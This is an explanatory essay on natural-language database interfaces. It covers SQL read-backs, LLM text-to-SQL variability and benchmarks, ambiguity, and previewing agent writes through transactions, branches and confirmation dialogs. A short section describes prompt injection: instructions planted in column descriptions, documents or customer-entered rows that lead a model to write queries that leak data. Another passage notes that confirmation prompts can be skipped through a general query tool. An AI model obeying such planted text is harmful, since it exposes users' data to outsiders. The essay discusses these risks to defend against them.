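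*Method and apparatus for paraphrasing information contained in logical forms*, a US patent, describes a system that sends the logical form of a question to an SQL translator and, separately, to a paraphraser. Users can catch errors in the logical form by reading the paraphrase, but they can't catch the SQL translator's errors this way because those errors don't change the paraphrase.

TQA and REMIT avoided this by generating their English from the formal query. As Androutsopoulos and colleagues explain, the English that TQA rebuilt from its SQL could expose a misinterpretation made at any stage of the translation. But a formal query contains little of the grammar needed for a good English sentence, so REMIT depended on a hand-made model of each database.

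A read-back made from the query can also distinguish queries that look almost the same. Hainline's program did this for relational algebra, a notation that builds queries from operations on whole tables. In one example, a speaking table lists the languages each person speaks, and a reading table lists the languages each person reads. The first query takes everybody in the speaking table and removes everybody in the reading table. The second removes from the speaking table each pair of person and language that is also in the reading table, then lists the people who remain. Someone who speaks French and German but reads only French appears only in the second result. The program described the first group as people who speak a language but read none, and the second as people who speak a language that they do not read.

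Generating the read-back from the query does not help if the words attached to the database are wrong or too vague. If the model describes every row of the borders table with the verb "border", a read-back of the faulty SQL will still read "countries that border Greece". Using the same dictionary in both directions can also hide errors. *A STEP Towards Realizing Codd's Vision of Rendezvous with the Casual User* (2007) presents a system that uses a single grammar, written by an administrator, to interpret questions and produce the English read-back. This saves work and keeps the vocabulary consistent. But if the administrator had linked "salary" to a column of bonuses, the system would translate "salary" into the wrong column and then back into "salary". The user would see the expected word and have no reason to object.

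### The limits of fixed rules

In *DBMSs Should Talk Back Too*, Ioannidis and Simitsis (2009) argue that database management systems should show users a query in English before running it, whoever or whatever wrote it. One of their example queries joins the employees table to itself through the departments table. The English version, "Find the names of employees who make more than their managers", is much easier to check. They expect English versions of insertions, deletions and updates to help too, although restating an update's condition does not tell the user which rows will change.

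The English has to be accurate, quick to understand, and unambiguous. Ioannidis and Simitsis show how these aims can conflict. Their method attaches phrases to tables and the links between them, and strings the phrases together. This works well for a query about movies with a particular actor. For a query that finds pairs of actors who have appeared in the same movie, it produces a long sentence that ends by requiring the first actor's ID to be larger than the second's. The query includes that condition only to stop each pair from appearing twice, so a person describing the query would leave it out.

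Some queries are harder to translate because the natural English sentence needs a word that has no direct counterpart in the SQL. One query groups movies by actor and keeps the actors for whom the number of different years equals one. Ioannidis and Simitsis want the English to be "Find actors whose movies are all in the same year", where "all" is the word with no counterpart. They put this among the queries that seemed impossible to translate well. A rule could still produce "actors whose movies have exactly one distinct year", which is accurate but takes more thought to understand.

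The form of the query also affects how easily it can be paraphrased. SQL can find Brad Pitt's movies with one flat query or with three queries nested inside each other. A simple English sentence is easy to derive from the flat version but, according to Ioannidis and Simitsis, almost impossible to derive from the nested one. A paraphraser could flatten the nested query first, but its paraphrase would then describe the flattened query, so the conversion must not change the result.

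### Explanations written by a language model

A large language model can easily describe a query in plain English, with a phrase like "actors whose movies are all in the same year". It can also write the SQL and an explanation in the same reply, with no hand-made model of the database. The model then bases the explanation on the request as well as on the SQL, so the explanation may not match the SQL.

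Suppose someone asks of the employees table "Who outside Sales earns at least 30?" and the model writes:

```
SELECT name FROM employees
WHERE department <> 'Sales' AND salary > 30;
```

The answer should be Adams and White, but this query returns only White, because it uses > and Adams earns exactly 30. The model may still generate the explanation "employees outside Sales who earn at least 30". That matches the request, so a user who can't read SQL will probably approve the query. A program that translated the SQL into English by fixed rules would write "more than 30", because its rule for > doesn't depend on what the user asked.

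A developer could instead have a second model explain the SQL without seeing the request. The second model could not copy "at least" from the user's question, so this error would be less likely. It could still misread a complicated condition or leave one out, and it might explain the same query differently the next time.

A compiled explanation can't depart from the query in this way, but its accuracy depends on its rules. Careless rules could describe all three earlier queries on tables R and S as "rows of R that are absent from S", even though nulls make their results differ. A developer could fix this mistake by correcting the rule responsible, whereas a language model has no single rule to correct.

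A tool could show both kinds of text. The model would write a readable summary, and a compiler would list the operation, the tables and every condition from the SQL that is about to run. In the salary example, the summary would have "at least 30" where the list would have "more than 30". A user who knows no SQL could then spot the mistake if they compared the two.

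## What changes when the translator is learned

A system with handwritten rules turns "at least 30" into `>= 30` every time because someone linked the phrase to the operator. A language model has no such link that a developer could look up. It learned in training which SQL tends to go with which request, and it writes a query by predicting one small piece at a time.

### How a model writes SQL

The pieces are tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. A developer puts everything the model needs into a prompt. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) tests models on the same data organized in different ways. Its simple prompt consists of the question, the statements that create the tables, and instructions to reply with only an SQL statement.

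The model computes, for every token it knows, the probability that this token comes next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and has the model repeat the calculation on the longer text. For the earlier question "Who outside Sales earns at least 30?", the query so far might be:

```
SELECT name FROM employees
WHERE department <> 'Sales' AND salary
```

The model might give `>=` a probability of 95% and `>` 4%. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. At zero, it should always pick the most likely one, which is `>=` here, but rewording the question could make `>` more likely. With either operator, the query continues with `30` and is valid SQL.

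Business systems put much more into the prompt. *AGENTNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at JPMorganChase that adds model-written descriptions of the tables and columns, prepared in advance, along with the keys that link the tables and business rules from the user. If this is too long, a search selects the columns that best match the words in the question. The model then doesn't see any column the search missed.

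A learned translator mostly fixes the narrow coverage that frustrated users of earlier systems. Someone who leaves out the second "bordering" in a question about the Baltic and Sweden will still get a query. The output is still SQL, so programs can check it and compile a read-back from it as before. Compared with earlier systems, this design loses something only in the steps before the query.

### Different SQL for the same request

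Given the same sentence and rules, LUNAR always produced the same query. *SQLStructEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models' queries vary by giving seven models 1,034 questions from Spider, a standard set of test questions from 2018, ten times each. Not counting trivial differences such as spacing and the order of conditions joined by AND, GPT-5-mini wrote an average of 1.9 different queries per question.

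Many of the differences were harmless. To count singers by country, a model might count rows in one attempt and singer IDs in the next, with the same result. On 35% of the questions, GPT-5-mini was right at least eight times out of ten while using more than one form of query.

Rewording a question had a larger effect. Zhou and colleagues paraphrased 200 questions, checked by hand that the meaning had not changed, and looked at which form of query each model used most often. At least one paraphrase changed GPT-5-mini's usual form on 180 of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's on 39. Listing the tables or columns in a different order changed it on 128 questions for GPT-5-mini and 13 for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of these changes are probably chance, since ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's usual form.

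Whether the answer changes matters more to the user. Anavi, Aisenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, ran GPT-4.1 100 times on each of 127 questions and recorded whether each result matched the expected one. On finance questions from the BIRD benchmark, the more common outcome, right or wrong, accounted for an average of 95% of a question's runs. On data from two business customers, the averages were 94% and 84%, so for the customer with the lower average, about one run in six had the other outcome. Setting the temperature to zero does not fully prevent this variation. Anavi and colleagues note that the output can still depend on how busy the server is.

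Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a query is correct either, since a question that the model gets wrong 100 times out of 100 counts as perfectly consistent by this measure.

### Mistakes without a source, questions without a refusal

A developer who finds a wrong condition can no longer trace it to a lexicon entry or a rule. A language model computes the query using billions of numbers, none of which stands for "at least". Adding a rule or an example to the prompt makes the mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it may change queries that used to be right.

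A system with a learned translator also loses the refusal that a word missing from the lexicon used to trigger. PRECISE refused to list the neighborhoods of Chicago, but a language model, which has no such lexicon, may use a column of districts or postal codes instead and return a table that looks fine. The prompt in *Same Data, Different Schemas* even requires SQL and nothing else, which leaves the model no approved way to decline.

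### Scores in 2026

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a natural-language request into an SQL statement. The original Spider benchmark no longer separates good systems from very good ones. Its successor, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, takes its problems from businesses whose databases often have more than 1,000 columns. When it came out in 2024, GPT-4o solved 10.1% of the tasks, compared with 86.6% on the original.

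*A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes BIRD, a set of 12,751 questions about 95 databases with messy, real-world values. Data engineers and students scored 92.96% on it. Many questions come with a hint, for example that the owner of an account has the type 'OWNER'. In 2024 an IBM system scored 67.86% with these hints and 57.13% without them, but an ordinary user would not know to supply them.

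Neither benchmark covers writes, but BIRD Team's *LiveSQLBench* (2025) does. In its smallest release, 90 of the 270 tasks require statements such as UPDATE or CREATE, and test cases check whether the statement had the intended effect. BIRD-Interact builds on LiveSQLBench. According to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), its tasks start with an ambiguous request, which the model has to clarify by questioning a simulated user, and continue with a follow-up. The benchmark's paper, *BIRD-INTERACT*, reports results for a fixed conversation and for an agent that decides its next step. The most recent figures for BIRD come from The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*.

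| benchmark | operations | system | score | source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider 2.0-Snow | reads | Native mini | 90.31% (May 2026) | XLANG Lab |
| BIRD | reads | Gemini-SQL2 | 80.04% (June 2026) | The Decoder |
| LiveSQLBench | reads and writes | Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent | 41.60% (March 2026) | BIRD Team |
| BIRD-Interact | reads and writes | GPT-5 | 17.00% as an agent, 8.67% in conversation | *BIRD-INTERACT* |

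All four systems predate the models of autumn 2026, so current scores may well be higher, especially in the last two rows. LiveSQLBench also has longer queries, requires more background knowledge, and combines reads and writes in a single leaderboard score, so the drop from the second row to the third does not show that writes are harder.

Much of a score depends on the software around the model. On Spider 2.0-Snow, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 25.78% with the benchmark's standard agent and 61.43% with an agent from the delivery company Meituan. Agents on this leaderboard submit tables of results instead of SQL, so a high score shows that the results matched, but not whether anyone could have understood the query.

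### Right answers from wrong queries, and the reverse

The usual measure is execution accuracy. The evaluator runs the generated query and a reference query written by an annotator on the same database, and counts the generated one as correct if the two results match. This is fairer than comparing the SQL itself, since many different queries can be right. But it tests a query on one set of data. Suppose the question is who has the highest salary, and two models answer:

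```
SELECT name FROM employees
ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 1;

SELECT name FROM employees
WHERE salary = (SELECT MAX(salary) FROM employees);
```

The first query sorts the employees by salary and keeps the top row. The second finds everyone who earns the maximum. Both return White, who earns 35, so both pass. If Adams got a raise to 35, the first query would leave out one of the two top earners. Zhou and colleagues point to ties, nulls and duplicates as the cases in which queries that matched on the test data give different results.

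Execution accuracy also marks some correct queries wrong. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a partner at bank AB. The reference query counts an account again for every such transaction and returns 2,260. A query that counts each account once returns 55 and is marked wrong, though 55 is surely the number most people would want.

This example comes from *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026). They found that about one in ten questions in BIRD's development set has a second reading that changes the answer. On 79 questions where they judged both readings valid, four models scored 25% by BIRD's standard and 57% when either reading counted as correct.

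In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found annotation errors in 52.8% of the questions in a small version of BIRD and 62.8% of those in Spider 2.0-Snow. Correcting part of BIRD changed individual agents' scores by −7% to +31% and moved some agents by up to nine places in the ranking. Unless XLANG Lab has since corrected Spider 2.0-Snow, a system that scores 90% on it must match the expected result on many flawed questions.

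So a score of 80% does not mean that one query in five is wrong, and finding out what the models get wrong requires a better experiment. Xu and colleagues ran one using BIRD questions that they had set aside for testing. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 answered between 49% and 74% of the questions correctly. When the researchers replaced each question with an exact description of the reference query in words, generated by a program and stating every filter, join and output column, accuracy rose to between 96% and 100%.

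Current models can write nearly all of the SQL in BIRD when given a precise description of what to compute. Most of their failures come from details that the question left out or that the model understood differently from the annotator. Some of these failures concern only the form of the answer, such as whether to report a name or an ID, which the description also specifies.

The experiment also shows how hard it has become to explain a mistake. Xu and colleagues took the questions that a model got right from the description but wrong from the original wording, and had Claude Opus 5.5 assign a cause to each error. Given the same evidence, GPT-6 Sol chose the same cause for only 53% of the questions.

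### Repairs that produce valid SQL

A language model can misspell a column or forget a bracket, which a handwritten query generator would not do. In 2021, PICARD addressed this by parsing the unfinished query after each proposed token and discarding any token that could not lead to valid SQL. In the salary example, PICARD would block a second `salary` directly after the first, but it would allow both `>=` and `>`, because both are grammatical.

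Ijaz (2026), in *SQL Query Engine*, points out that PICARD needs the model's probabilities for each token, which many commercial services do not provide. Developers now more often use structured output, where they specify a format, usually in JSON, and the service makes the model's reply conform to it. If the format is just a text field for the SQL, that field can still contain any text.

A more detailed format gives more control. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5-mini fill in a JSON form with separate entries for the tables, joins, conditions, grouping and sorting. A conventional program then compiled the form into SQL by fixed rules. (Some agent tools work in a similar way, taking arguments from the model and building the SQL themselves.) The results on Spider show how much of the problem this solves:

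| stage | share of attempts |
|---|---|
| the JSON was valid | 99.8% |
| the program could compile it | 97.1% |
| the SQL ran | 95.9% |
| the result was correct | 78.5% |

Accuracy was 4.3 percentage points higher when the model produced a form for a compiler to turn into SQL than when it wrote SQL directly. However, about 17 in 100 attempts produced a query that ran and gave the wrong result. The form restores only part of the old derivation, because the model still predicts the form from the English. Like a logical query, the form is an intermediate step that a developer can read, and a fault in the SQL must come from either the form or the compiler.

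Another common repair is to run the query and try again if it fails. Ijaz's program sends the query to PostgreSQL and, if the database returns an error, passes the full message back to the model. The message may name the column the model probably meant. On 437 BIRD questions, these retries raised the accuracy of an open-weight model by 4.6 points, to 49.0%.

The program accepts a query as soon as it runs without an error and returns at least one row. It ignores the model's own assessment of the query, because models sometimes change queries that were already correct. This is sensible, but it means the program can accept a query based on a misreading on the first attempt. The query with `salary > 30` runs and returns White, so the program accepts it.

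The loop can also reject a correct query. Nobody in Sales earns more than 30, so the right answer to "Who in Sales earns more than 30?" is an empty table. The program treats an empty table as a failure, prompts the model for a new query, and accepts the first one that returns anybody. AgentNLQ, which scored 78.1% on BIRD, also checks for empty results and implausible row counts. These signs are worth investigating, but they can't establish whether the query fits the request.

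In Ijaz's loop, the model may reword the user's request between attempts to fit the database, so anyone who inspects the final query needs to compare it with the original request. The program also executes every draft before anyone has approved it. Ijaz protects the data by opening all connections as read-only, but a system that performs writes cannot do this.

### Asking and declining

None of these repairs helps the system detect that it should not have written a query yet. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect this themselves, using 5,855 generated questions about databases from BIRD and Spider. Some were ambiguous, such as "List recent courses", where "recent" could mean any period. Others had no answer in the database. The model could write SQL, ask a simulated user for clarification or explain why it could not answer.

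The ten models treated about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable. When the researchers told them which kind of problem a question had, their accuracy on ambiguous questions in the BIRD-based set rose from 53.7% to 64.6%. The models used clarifications well. After a relevant reply, their SQL scored on average within 3 points of what it scored when the prompt contained the intended meaning from the start.

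The true rate of missed ambiguity may be somewhat lower than half. Language models wrote the questions, and two experts who examined a sample found both readings natural in only 84.3% of the ambiguous cases. On the other hand, the simulated users could always supply the missing information, and real users may not be able to.

Xu and colleagues studied a less visible kind of ambiguity: how to calculate a number. Suppose a user asks for the average rental price per day of a group of films, where one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50. Both methods are reasonable, and a user who sees only one result has no reason to suspect there is another.

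They built 204 tests like this one, each with one request that left the choice open and two that specified it. The prompt told the models to state any important assumption and to add SQL for other readings. The models computed 80% to 98% of the specified versions correctly. But in the tests where a model could compute both versions, it often didn't return both for the open request. Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both in 58% of these tests, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. The models often did not mention that there was a choice.

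Running the model several times usually does not reveal the other reading. On 55 of the tests, each model attempted the SQL five times, and no model produced both readings in more than 14 of them. A developer who treated agreement between runs as a sign of confidence would conclude that most of these requests were clear.

Commercial products mostly stop when a question is ambiguous. According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects a question that its classifier marks as ambiguous and suggests alternatives, while Databricks' Genie asks for clarification if the people who set it up told it to. Xu and colleagues instead propose that one call to the model decide whether the request is ambiguous, and a separate call then answer each reading. The user sees one answer with a note on the other reading and its result.

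This raised the share of open requests that got every reading by 29 to 63 percentage points compared with returning a single answer, without making the answers to clear requests less precise. In simulated conversations, it also took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking first. It saves turns only when the system is free to run both queries. For a write, the system would have to show both statements and wait for the user.

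Many systems rewrite the request after the user answers a clarifying question, and the new version sometimes loses the user's choice by dropping a column or changing a formula. Xu and colleagues kept the original request and added the choice as an extra clause, which raised the share of correct queries by 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

When the database can't answer a question, asking the user to clarify does not help, and the system should decline. *LatentRefusal* (2026) describes a gate that makes this decision before the model writes any SQL. The gate uses the model's internal state as it processes the question and the schema, which is faster than generating several queries and comparing them. Mismatches are hard to detect because the schema makes up most of the prompt, while the sign of a mismatch may be only one or two words. PRECISE refused questions by a fixed criterion, but a gate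 like this predicts whether a question is answerable, so it can reject an answerable question or accept an unanswerable one.

### Text that steers the query

In a hand-built system, table contents could enter a query only as values. PRECISE, for example, could use the name "HP" only in a condition. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the schema, the business rules, any sample rows and the user's question as one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark each part, but the model may still act on an instruction in the wrong part.

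Even harmless text can change the query that the model writes. Zhou and colleagues found that reordering the tables changed GPT-5-mini's usual query on most of the questions they tested. Annotators of different benchmarks have different habits in counting and handling ties, and Xu and colleagues warn that example queries in a prompt can pass these habits on to the model.

An attacker could exploit this, which would be a form of prompt injection. The text could be in a document that the system consults, a column description, or a row that a customer filled in through a web form. The attacker does not need access to the database, because the query runs with the rights of the user who asks the question.

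The effect can also last after the system has read the text. Ijaz's program shows the model sample rows from every table, has it write a description of the database, and stores the description for later questions in the same session. Something in one row that distorted the description could affect queries about other tables.

The repairs offer little protection here. A query that serves an outsider can follow the grammar, run at the first attempt and be the same every time. A check for ambiguity may find nothing, since the user's request was clear. A read-only connection prevents changes to the data but allows a SELECT that fetches more than the user asked for. Database permissions limit the damage to data the user is allowed to see, which in a payroll office includes every salary. A read-back compiled from the SQL would still list the salary column, so a user who had asked only for names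 and departments might notice it.

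## Requests that change data

A read-back of an UPDATE can be accurate and still leave out its side effects, which depend on the data. When a request only retrieves data, the user can look at the answer and ask again if it seems wrong, but after a change the system may report only that it has finished.

### A new manager for Brown

Davidson and Kaplan show what can go wrong in a dialogue about the tables of employees and departments. The user asks for the employees and their managers and gets five pairs, with Jones listed as the manager of Brown, Smith and Pullum. The user then types "Change Brown's manager from Jones to Baker", and the system replies "Done".

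Next the user asks for the average salary of Jones's employees, and the answer is $0. The user then asks for a list of Jones's employees and gets no results. The user repeats the first question and finds that Brown, Smith and Pullum now all report to Baker.

Since the database records managers by department, the system could make Baker the manager of Sales, or it could move Brown to Marketing, which Baker already manages:

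```
-- Sales gets a new manager
UPDATE departments SET manager = 'Baker'
WHERE department = 'Sales';

-- Brown moves to Marketing
UPDATE employees SET department = 'Marketing'
WHERE name = 'Brown';
```

Each statement changes one stored row:

| update | row before | row after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales gets a new manager | Sales, Jones | Sales, Baker |
| Brown moves to Marketing | Brown, 25, Sales | Brown, 25, Marketing |

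But they have different effects on the list of managers that the user saw:

| name | manager before | if Sales gets a new manager | if Brown moves to Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Fisher | Fisher | Fisher |
| White | Baker | Baker | Baker |
| Brown | Jones | Baker | Baker |
| Smith | Jones | Baker | Jones |
| Pullum | Jones | Baker | Jones |

The system in the dialogue gave Sales a new manager. The request had seemed clear to the user, who saw a list and wanted to change one entry. The user may not have known that the database had departments.

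### Translating a change to the view

Davidson and Kaplan state the problem formally. Let D be the database and F the function that turns it into what the user sees. In the example, F joins the two tables and keeps only names and managers, so F(D) is the list of five pairs. The user's request u is a change to that list. The database doesn't store the list, so the system has to find T(u), a change to the underlying tables, for which

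```
F(T(u)(D)) = u(F(D))
```

The left side changes the tables and then computes the list, while the right side changes the list directly, which gives the result the user has in mind. Moving Brown to Marketing makes the two sides equal. Giving Sales a new manager does not, because it changes three entries in the list but the user asked to change only one.

There may be no such T(u), exactly one, or many. F discards information, in this case the departments, so different databases can produce the same list. If F could be reversed, every request would have exactly one translation.

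A system that insisted on the equation would refuse any request that it could fulfill only with side effects. Davidson and Kaplan therefore also consider changes that do what the user literally asked but alter something else as well. They distinguish three kinds of troublesome request:

- An impossible request cannot be carried out in any way, because of constraints that the user may not know about. For example, Smith can't have employee number 103 if Adams has it and numbers must be unique.
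- An ambiguous request can be carried out in several ways, like the one about Brown.
- A pathological request can be carried out only with unwanted side effects. The request about Brown would be pathological if the new manager did not already run a department. Short of inventing a department, the system could then only replace Jones as manager of Sales.

### How PIQUE chose an update

Davidson and Kaplan's prototype, PIQUE, handled an update in four phases, the first of which was to work out the user's view of the database from the conversation. A question about employees and managers produced a view with just those two columns. PIQUE needed departments to connect employees to managers, but left departments out of the view because the user had not mentioned them. It compared each update with the most recent view first and then with older ones. If none fitted, it derived a view from the update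 itself. PIQUE could underestimate what a user knew, which made its explanations "pedantic, rather than mysterious".

In the second phase, PIQUE generated candidate updates. Almost any request has infinitely many candidates if the program may invent records, so PIQUE considered only changes along the path through the database that the user's wording implied. Suppose the Totor is in dock 12 in Naples and is the only ship there. "Change Totor to Pequod" can only mean renaming the ship. "Change the ship in dock 12 to Pequod" can also mean moving the Pequod into that dock. "Change the ship in Naples to Pequod" adds a third possibility, assigning Naples a different dock that has the Pequod in it. In a question, the three descriptions would be interchangeable because they all refer to the same ship.

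The third phase ranked the candidates by how little they changed the user's view. This idea came from the philosopher David Lewis, who argued that to judge whether kangaroos would topple over without tails, one should imagine a world where they have no tails but which otherwise differs as little as possible from ours. PIQUE likewise looked for a database in which Baker was Brown's manager but which was otherwise as close as possible to the current one.

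Kaplan and Davidson's *Interpreting Natural Language Database Updates* describes an earlier pilot that compared the side effects each candidate update would have on the current data. The choice therefore depended on who worked in Sales at the time. If Brown were the only person there, both updates would look equally harmless. PIQUE instead tested whether an update could have side effects on any possible data.

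To check a change for side effects, it used a graph of the view, with the tables as nodes. An arrow ran from employees to departments because each employee belonged to exactly one department. If arrows led from the changed table to every other table in the view, the change could not have side effects there. Moving Brown passed the test because it changed the employees table, which had an arrow to departments. Changing the manager of Sales failed because no arrow led from departments back to employees. The test used only the structure of the database, so it took no longer when there were more rows.

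PIQUE preferred updates in this order:

1. updates with no side effects on the current view
2. updates with side effects on the current view
3. updates that went against a guideline, such as a designer's note that a column rarely changes
4. updates that broke a constraint of the database, which PIQUE never carried out but could use to explain a refusal

PIQUE used the guidelines to interpret the request "Move Adams from SD to LA". The database recorded locations by department, so PIQUE could either move Adams's whole department, Inventory, to Los Angeles or transfer Adams to Marketing, which was already there. It transferred Adams because the designer had marked department locations as rarely changing.

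In the last phase, PIQUE carried out the best candidate if there was one and told the user about any side effects. If every candidate broke a constraint, it explained why it could not make the change. If the ranking ended in a tie, it asked the user.

One such tie arose when Lasker ran Division I, which contained Sales and Inventory, and Kline and Hannan shared Division II. The user typed "Replace Lasker with Kline as VP in charge of the Sales dept". PIQUE could put Kline in charge of Division I, which would also replace Lasker with Kline for Inventory, or move Sales to Division II, which would also make Hannan a vice president for Sales. It showed the user these side effects and dropped the request if the user could not decide.

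The question to the user did not mention divisions because the user hadn't mentioned them. Someone who had never heard of divisions could still answer it, but would have found it hard to choose between two UPDATE statements about them.

Judging effects by what the user has seen can also miss changes the user might care about. PIQUE found no side effects when it transferred Adams to Marketing, but the transfer changed Adams's manager from Fisher to Baker. The user had asked only about locations, so managers were not in the view. Davidson and Kaplan write that the request was fulfilled exactly, but a user who wanted Adams to do the same job from Los Angeles would disagree.

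Davidson and Kaplan acknowledge that a system with more knowledge of its subject would probably choose better, though there are some intentions that no program could infer. For example, the user might have wanted the company to fire Brown and hire a different Brown to work for Baker. PIQUE also accepted only a narrow range of English, and they demonstrate it with worked examples, not a trial with users.

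### Counting rows and comparing values

A language model could answer the request about Brown with either UPDATE and not mention the other. Ordinary database features can show the user much of what PIQUE worked out, and the simplest is a count of the rows that the statement would change. PerSQL's *Propose / apply*, a page from a small database vendor, describes how an agent first proposes a write. For an UPDATE or DELETE with a condition, the server counts the rows that meet the condition and returns the count with a token, which the agent sends back to carry out the write. The estimate in PerSQL's example is 248,912 rows, which should warn a user who expected to change only one. For some statements, such as an INSERT that takes its rows from a query, PerSQL gives no estimate but still lets the agent proceed.

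A count can't help with Brown, because both statements change one row. The user needs to see the values. Version 18 of PostgreSQL, as Leach, in *Postgres 18*, explains, can return the old and new contents of each row that a statement changes. The manual page PostgreSQL's *Returning Data from Modified Rows* uses this to list products with their old price, new price and the difference. A program can do the same inside a transaction and then cancel the change:

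```
BEGIN;
UPDATE departments SET manager = 'Baker'
WHERE department = 'Sales'
RETURNING department, old.manager AS old_manager,
          new.manager AS new_manager;
ROLLBACK;
```

This returns one row with the values Sales, Jones and Baker. Smith and Pullum don't appear, because their own rows in the employees table stay the same. To find them, the program has to run the query for employees and managers before and after the update and compare the results:

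```
BEGIN;
SELECT employees.name, departments.manager
FROM employees, departments
WHERE employees.department = departments.department;

UPDATE departments SET manager = 'Baker'
WHERE department = 'Sales';

SELECT employees.name, departments.manager
FROM employees, departments
WHERE employees.department = departments.department;
ROLLBACK;
```

The two SELECT statements compute F(D) and F(T(u)(D)), so the program can find the actual side effects without PIQUE's graph. Somebody still has to choose which queries to compare. A developer could follow PIQUE and use queries whose results the user has seen, but a user who delegated a long task to an agent may not have seen any results. Adding a query about locations or departments would expose changes that PIQUE left out.

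A program could also leave the transaction open while the user reads the comparison, but PostgreSQL would keep the changed rows locked against other writers until the user responded, which could take a long time. Cancelling the trial and running the statement again after approval avoids this wait, although the data may have changed in the meantime.

### Trying the change on a branch

A branch gives the user more time to check a change. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated state of a database that can change independently of its parent while sharing as much unchanged data with it as possible. Unlike an open transaction, a branch can persist, and several can exist side by side. A program could therefore put Baker in charge of Sales on one branch, move Brown to Marketing on another, and show the user both lists. USL could answer an ambiguous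 question by running both queries, and branches allow the same approach for writes.

Without branches, an agent has worse ways to test a change. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), which presents a small database that runs in a web browser, lists three: copying the entire database and restoring it after a failure, working on a scratch table and merging the result by hand, or keeping an undo log in the application. In Zeta-Lite, the agent can type CREATE BRANCH, and the rows it then inserts stay on the branch.

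*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at the database company Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. In the *BranchBench* tests, Neon took 25 times as long as its competitor Dolt to create a branch, while reads in Dolt became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. These delays are a serious problem for an agent that tries thousands of possibilities, but a preview for a person needs only one or two branches.

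Here it matters more that the user can see how the branch differs from the original. Dolt was the only production system in the comparison with first-class support for both comparing and merging branches. *Cursor for SQL* (2026), by Dolt's maker DoltHub, demonstrates a preview of an agent's changes. The agent adds stock-market data to a database, and the program highlights the changed tables, offers to show only the changed rows and lists all uncommitted changes. The agent waits for the user's confirmation before committing them. When the demonstration is repeated with an ordinary MySQL database, the agent inserts the rows immediately, and the user has to write queries to see what it added.

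Neon offers a similar procedure for migrations, which are changes to the structure of a database. Glama's *Neon MCP Server*, a page in a directory of tools for agents, describes a "Start" command that runs the migration on a temporary branch and prompts the model to test it there. A "Commit" command then completes the migration. In an example from Neon, the user replies "yeah do it", and the agent adds a new column to the production database and removes the temporary branch. The server also has a general tool for running SQL, so an agent's ordinary UPDATE can run without these two steps.

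### What confirmation dialogs show

Many tools ask the user before an agent writes to a database, but most of their dialogs describe the statement instead of its effects. One of the more detailed ones belongs to an agent for Datasette, an open-source program for exploring databases. Willison (2026), in *datasette-agent 0.3a0*, introduced its execute_write_sql tool in June 2026 with a table of pelican sightings. The user types "I saw 4 pelicans flying over the harbor". The dialog then shows:

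- the database and the full INSERT statement
- the values to insert, which are 4 and "Flying over the harbor"
- the operation, the table and the required permissions
- a Yes button and a No button

This is an almost complete preview of an insertion, since the user can see the whole new row. The same layout would be less informative for an UPDATE, because it has no place for the number of rows or their old values. If the agent tried to give Sales a new manager, the dialog would not mention Smith or Pullum, but it would name the departments table, which might warn a user who expected a change to an employee.

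MongoDB, a database that stores documents instead of rows, has a tool that lets agents delete many documents at once. According to code reproduced by Glama, the tool's confirmation message shows the database, the collection, the filter and a warning that the deletion is permanent. The user learns how many documents matched only after the tool has deleted them.

Some dialogs show less than that. According to DBeaver's *AI command*, the database client runs SELECT queries immediately and by default asks before making changes. Its dialog states the type of query, but the user has to click "Show Query" to see the SQL. DBeaver's *AI Assistant settings* also describes an option to run a statement that changes data but leave it uncommitted until the user commits it by hand. This is probably the better check because the user can look at the changed rows before committing, though it takes more work.

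A reviewer may also be able to correct the statement. In a tutorial from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, the agent pauses before it runs a query so that the reviewer can approve the call, edit its arguments or send the agent feedback.

These dialogs don't always appear. The MongoDB server relies on the client program to display its question, and MongoDB's *Security, Governance, and Auditability* warns that if the client doesn't support such questions, the server runs the tool without confirmation. Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* describes the same behavior in Couchbase's server. That server also requires confirmation by tool rather than by action, so even if an administrator requires it for the tool that deletes a document, the agent can still delete the document through the general query tool without confirmation.

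A tool's label can be misleading too. MongoDB labels its aggregate tool as read-only, but a query sent through it can include a stage that overwrites an entire collection. MongoDB's server checks for such stages and prompts for confirmation, again only if the client supports it.

Users can also turn off the confirmation prompts. Willison's release has an `--unsafe` option that approves every write automatically, and JetBrains' *AI Tools* describes settings in the database program DataGrip that let agents modify data in all databases without confirmation.

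### Effects that a preview misses

A write can cause further changes through triggers, which are code that the database runs automatically when somebody changes a table. The old and new values that PostgreSQL returns include what triggers did to the changed row, but not any changes they made to other tables.

Links between tables can have the same effect. Suppose a designer has set up the database to delete employees along with their department, and an agent sends this statement:

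```
DELETE FROM departments WHERE department = 'Sales';
```

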